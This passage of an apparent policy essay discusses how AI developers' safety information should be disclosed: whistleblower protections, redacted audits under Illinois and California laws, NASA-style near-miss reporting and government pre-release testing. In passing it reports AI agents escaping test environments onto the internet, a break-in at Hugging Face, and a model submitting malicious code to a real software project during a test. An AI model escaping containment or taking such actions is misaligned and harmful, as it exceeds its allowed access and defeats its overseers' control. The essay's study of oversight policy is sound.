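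None of the American protections would clearly have covered their conversations with Greenblatt. SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to officials and within the company, but not reports to a researcher at an independent safety group. If any of the three reported a danger or a violation internally, the law might protect that report, but they would have to show that it contributed to the firing. Employees take a legal risk when they ask an outside expert whether a danger is real.

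### Keeping secrets out of the wrong hands

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to restrict what its staff tell outsiders. A researcher who knows why a safeguard failed may also know how to defeat it, and a disgruntled engineer could give a rival valuable methods while claiming to warn the public. A company also cannot check what its employees revealed if they used disappearing private messages.

Legislators have mostly answered this objection by limiting who may receive a protected report. Bullock and Arnold noted that the federal bill protects warnings of danger made to officials or within the company, but not to the media or watchdog groups. The biologist could give an investigator her full results, including the name of the pathogen, without putting them on the internet. Her report would create a data hazard only if the agency let it leak, and it would give the company's competitors no information.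 Limiting the recipients works well where the agency has secure systems and staff who understand the reports.

Reporting to an agency fails if the agency does nothing. Gitau and colleagues proposed protecting people who go public after other channels have failed, when those channels would clearly be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. They would exclude classified information. The EU's directive already has a similar rule, which lets a person go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within a set time, usually three months. The person must also have had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The biologist could probably justify announcing that the company had left out an alarming result, but she would not need to publish the experiment.

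The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps AI employees raise concerns, runs a service called Third Opinion for employees who aren't yet sure there is anything to report. They can ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Asking "how worrying is it if a model passes this kind of test?" reveals much less than sharing the test itself, and the answer may persuade the employee that there is nothing to report.

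## Ways to disclose without publishing everything

Lawmakers can require a developer to disclose information without making all of it public, much as an employee can get expert advice without handing over a secret test result. They can restrict the details to a few readers, publish a verdict without the evidence, or delay publication until the danger has passed. Under each method, the public has to trust somebody it can't fully check.

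### Different details for different readers

Kolt and colleagues proposed that government and other developers receive safety-critical reports, while independent experts receive the key information in those reports. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* applies the same idea to an emergency. The public would learn whether the company had paused access to the model, who was investigating and when to expect the next update. Officials and evaluators would get a much fuller account. Details of an exploit would go only to people who needed them to assess or repair it.

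The EU's documentation form already sorts facts by intended reader. The largest developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and threats to their models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how this agreement is used, so outsiders can't tell whether it works. A company that shares news of a dangerous capability also shows rivals how far ahead it is, which can speed up a race.

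If developers send everything to a regulator, the regulator's files become a target for hackers. In January 2024, hackers broke into an online tool where the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no sign that the hackers had copied anything, but it had to warn the plants of the possibility.

A regulator can reduce this risk by leaving the most dangerous files with the developer and keeping only a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator can later demand a file and check that the developer hasn't rewritten it. But a fingerprint can't show that the file was truthful in the first place.

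### A public verdict on private evidence

Investors read an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing its invoices. Illinois will apply the same approach to AI safety from 2028. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor whatever it reasonably needs, including the unredacted originals of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its own premises and may restrict copying or note-taking.

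The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An auditor can therefore check whether a company has misused its right to redact, while SB 53 gives no outsider the right to do so.

However, the developer redacts the audit report too, and the state receives the redacted version. If the developer cut an embarrassing finding, the auditor would know, but confidentiality terms might stop it from telling anyone. The audit also covers only the section of the law on frameworks and published reports. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor who discovered an unreported escape would have to treat it as a failure to follow the framework.

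*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that auditors will test each company against the company's own standards. A developer that sets its danger threshold too high could pass every year.

California's two audit laws of September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. The table uses the texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026).

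| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an auditor | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who may audit | A firm with "demonstrated competence" and access to experts on frontier-model safety | The state can designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", under criteria due by 2028 | From 2029, only registered auditors may check compliance with state law |
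| Independence | No financial interest in either direction | No operational dependence on the company | No auditing one's own work; no job talks during the audit; no staff who worked on the subject for the company in the past year |
| Payment by the company | Allowed if it doesn't depend on the result | Same | Reasonable pay allowed |
| What the public gets | Summary and redacted report | The state's criteria for auditors | Auditors' registration details and procedures |

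Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, which doesn't have to publish it. But the report must list anything the auditor could not examine, so there is a record if the company withholds evidence.

Legislators weakened AB 1405's independence rules before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them seek one within days of finishing their report.

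They also removed a reward for certification from SB 813. Under an early version, courts would have presumed at the start of any injury lawsuit that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. That would have given companies a strong reason to get certified, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. This is probably the better rule, though it gives companies less reason to pay for an audit.

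The California Chamber of Commerce objected that AI auditing has no objective standards. Its witness, Laura Bennett, said that a registry without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The objection is reasonable, since there is no agreed way to measure, for example, whether a developer could regain control of an escaped agent. But financial auditing also lacked objective standards in its early years, and demand for audits helped create them.

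Suitable auditors will be hard to find. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. For instance, the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and a court might have to decide whether that counts as a financial interest. Illinois could reduce companies' influence by choosing the auditors itself. It already charges large developers for the cost of running the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way.

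A yearly audit would also probably come too late to catch a problem like the one at OpenAI. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026), CalMatters reported that Governor Newsom had asked experts whether to station evaluators inside the leading companies. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in favor of standards for independent evaluators. An embedded evaluator could have asked about OpenAI's agents in May, but people who work inside a company tend to adopt its views. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stations examiners inside large banks, and a review it commissioned in 2009 found that they often deferred to the bankers.

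California may soon go further. On November 18 Newsom released recommendations to require independent testing throughout a model's development, widen incident reporting and let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

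### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning. Similarly, OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet in May 2026, but other developers did not search their own records until after the July break-in.

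The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA reports of things that went wrong. Analysts read them, sometimes call for details, and then remove the names. NASA warns the aviation authorities about urgent hazards and puts the anonymous reports in a public database, where anyone can look for patterns. The system receives more than 100,000 reports a year.

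People report because they get something in return. The Federal Aviation Administration won't fine a pilot or suspend a license over an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA runs the reporting system because pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

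GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends a compulsory version for AI. Developers would have to report near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use, and preserve the relevant data. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases, and officials would check that companies had fixed the cause and shared the lesson. Kara also suggests a trial of "safe harbor", legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

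Safe harbor can lower the cost of disclosure. In the earlier example, a developer could expect to save money by staying silent if the chance of getting caught was below 25%. If safe harbor cut the cost of disclosure from $10 million to $4 million, that chance would have to be below 10%.

Safe harbor could protect a reckless company merely because it filled in a form. Aviation's exclusions suggest how to limit that protection. A developer could get safe harbor for an agent that escaped a test and harmed nobody, but not for one that broke into another company, or for a failure the developer had already reported but not fixed.

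Anonymity is harder to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a journalist could often guess which one an account described. Officials could wait until several developers had reported the same weakness before publishing the pattern. But the delay would also protect the companies from criticism during the months when it might do the most good.

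A reporting system limited to developers would also miss incidents involving models that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cited University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a stranger ran the worm, no developer would be monitoring it. Aviation reporting systems accept reports from individuals as well as companies, and an AI incident reporting system that did the same could receive reports from people who noticed the worm.

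### Publishing later

The US Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. Officials can speak freely in the meantime, and they know that historians will eventually read what they said. A similar rule for AI could make a company's confidential reports public on a fixed date.

A five-year delay in disclosure would be too long. If a developer releases a model every four months, even a one-year delay means readers learn about a model three generations out of date. They can still judge whether the company told the truth, but they can no longer influence its decision to release the model.

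Some information is better disclosed after a particular event than on a fixed date. A developer could wait until it has repaired a safeguard to explain how someone got past it, much as security researchers wait for a patch before publishing details of a vulnerability.

Publication delays also tend to grow. The one-year limit on access to chemical plants' worst-case scenarios, for example, led to lasting restrictions. A law can counter this by making publication automatic unless the regulator gives a written reason for each extension and at least announces that it granted one.

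### Government tests before release

A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to rely on the developer's summary. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

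Such tests can work well. In 2025 CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The public learned of the flaws after OpenAI had fixed them, when disclosure could do little harm.

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, published an account of one of its own failures, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a test that the institute ran in July with internet access on, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. A testing body that publishes its own mistakes gives outsiders some reason to trust what it says about companies.

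The US government has been much less open. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that the tests under the May agreements would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but that officials had not disclosed the agreements' details or what would happen if a model did badly.

The White House then wrote a separate framework for voluntary reviews. Officials met the August 1 deadline set by President Trump's June order, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On August 4 they went over the framework with the leading companies. The public knows that participation is voluntary and that the framework concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities. Goryachev (2026) also reported in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that developers can submit a model for testing up to 30 days before release.

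The evaluation standards are classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and only participating companies see the rest. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that this leaves researchers, policymakers, American allies and other companies guessing. Semafor pointed out that a company outside the briefings might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

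Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train its model on them and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government. Those risks don't apply to the procedure, so the White House could publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and what happens to a model that fails. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was sound or was motivated by a political favor or a grudge.

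Government testing also depends on having enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would make CAISI's evaluations mandatory but let developers release a model if the center missed its deadline. CAISI could not block a release in any case. If it had too few staff to meet the deadline, developers could release models before their evaluations were finished.

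### How much detail, and which incidents first

California still has to settle much of this for SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the state's early choices will shape its approach for years. The choices they listed were which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incoming information about incidents. They also wanted California to build up its supply of evaluators and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

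Several contributors have since changed jobs. Michael Chen now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the project and Kokotajlo's co-author in 2024, is at OpenAI. All three finished their work on it before they moved, according to its list of authors. These moves show how small the field is, though they don't discredit the advice. The people who design, run and undergo the checks are often former colleagues.

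The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gave developers a reason to make vaguer promises in their frameworks. California could counter this by requiring the public version to state at least each threshold, what the company does when a model crosses it, and who decides. A confidential annex could hold the test questions and security arrangements, and an auditor could check that it matches the public version.

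On sorting incidents, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, proposed criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* sets out the steps:

1. Check that AI helped cause the incident, and that it isn't an excluded kind, such as military use.
2. Escalate at once if it involves help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
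3. Otherwise, decide whether to judge the incident alone or as part of a pattern, then rate the harm on a five-level scale.
4. If the harm is too low to escalate, check whether countries still need to cooperate to stop it from spreading.

The Hugging Face break-in would have reached officials at the second step, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents and this test, unlike SB 53's, doesn't require an injury. A short list of concrete triggers is also quicker to apply than a definition that relies on words like "critical". A 2022 federal law requires reports of major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the Institute for Security and Technology noted that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count.

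### Who should see what

Suppose a large American developer is about to release a model that it will run on its own servers. In a trial, novices using the model completed 40% of the steps in making a dangerous pathogen, compared with 15% for novices without it. In an earlier test, an agent escaped onto the internet, but staff stopped it before it accessed anyone else's systems. The table shows one reasonable way to sort six pieces of the company's information.

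| Item | Public | Regulator | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text when it takes effect, with all older versions | Confidential annex at the same time | Auditor sees both |
| Hazardous test result | At release: the threshold crossed, the size of the trial and the safeguards added | The scores, before release | Government testers see everything, on company premises, before release |
| Training compute | At release: a range, such as 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Exact figure when the model crosses the legal threshold | Auditor sees the exact figure |
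| Contained escape | Number of escapes at each company, every quarter | Full account within 72 hours | Other developers learn the cause within weeks, without the company's name |
| Internal-use risk assessment | Summary at release or after a year, whichever comes first | Full assessment every three months | Auditor sees the full assessment |
| Lobbying positions | Position and proposed wording on each bill, within days | Same | Same |

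The case for publishing a detail of the framework depends on whether it would help a reader catch a broken promise more than it would help an attacker. A threshold clearly meets that test, but a plan of the server room doesn't.

How much of the pathogen result to disclose depends on whether anyone can remove the danger. The company can strengthen its safeguards but can't change the biology, so it should keep the steps themselves secret indefinitely. The 40% figure is harder to decide, because an attacker would learn from it that this model is worth trying. The company could publish it once government testers had tried and failed to get past the safeguards. If the company planned to let people download the weights, it would have to decide whether to release the model at all before deciding whether to publish the figure.

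Disclosing compute as a range would limit what a rival could calculate from it. Even if the rival knew the number of parameters, a threefold range would leave its estimate of the amount of training data uncertain by a factor of three. Readers would still learn roughly how large the model was.

The case for leniency over the agent's escape depends on whether the company would otherwise have kept quiet about it. Safe harbor makes sense because nobody was harmed, and the quarterly count still lets the public see which company keeps having accidents. If the agent had entered someone else's system, the victim would need to know immediately, and the company should lose safe harbor.

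The main question about the internal-use assessment is when to publish it, since news of a powerful model is most likely to alarm rivals before its release. The one-year limit stops a company from keeping an assessment secret forever by never releasing the model.

Lobbying positions need no protected channel, since they can't help anyone build a weapon or copy a model. Companies may object that disclosure is awkward, or argue in court that the state is compelling them to speak. The deadline matters more here than for most other items, because disclosure after the vote is of little use to anyone who wanted to challenge the position.
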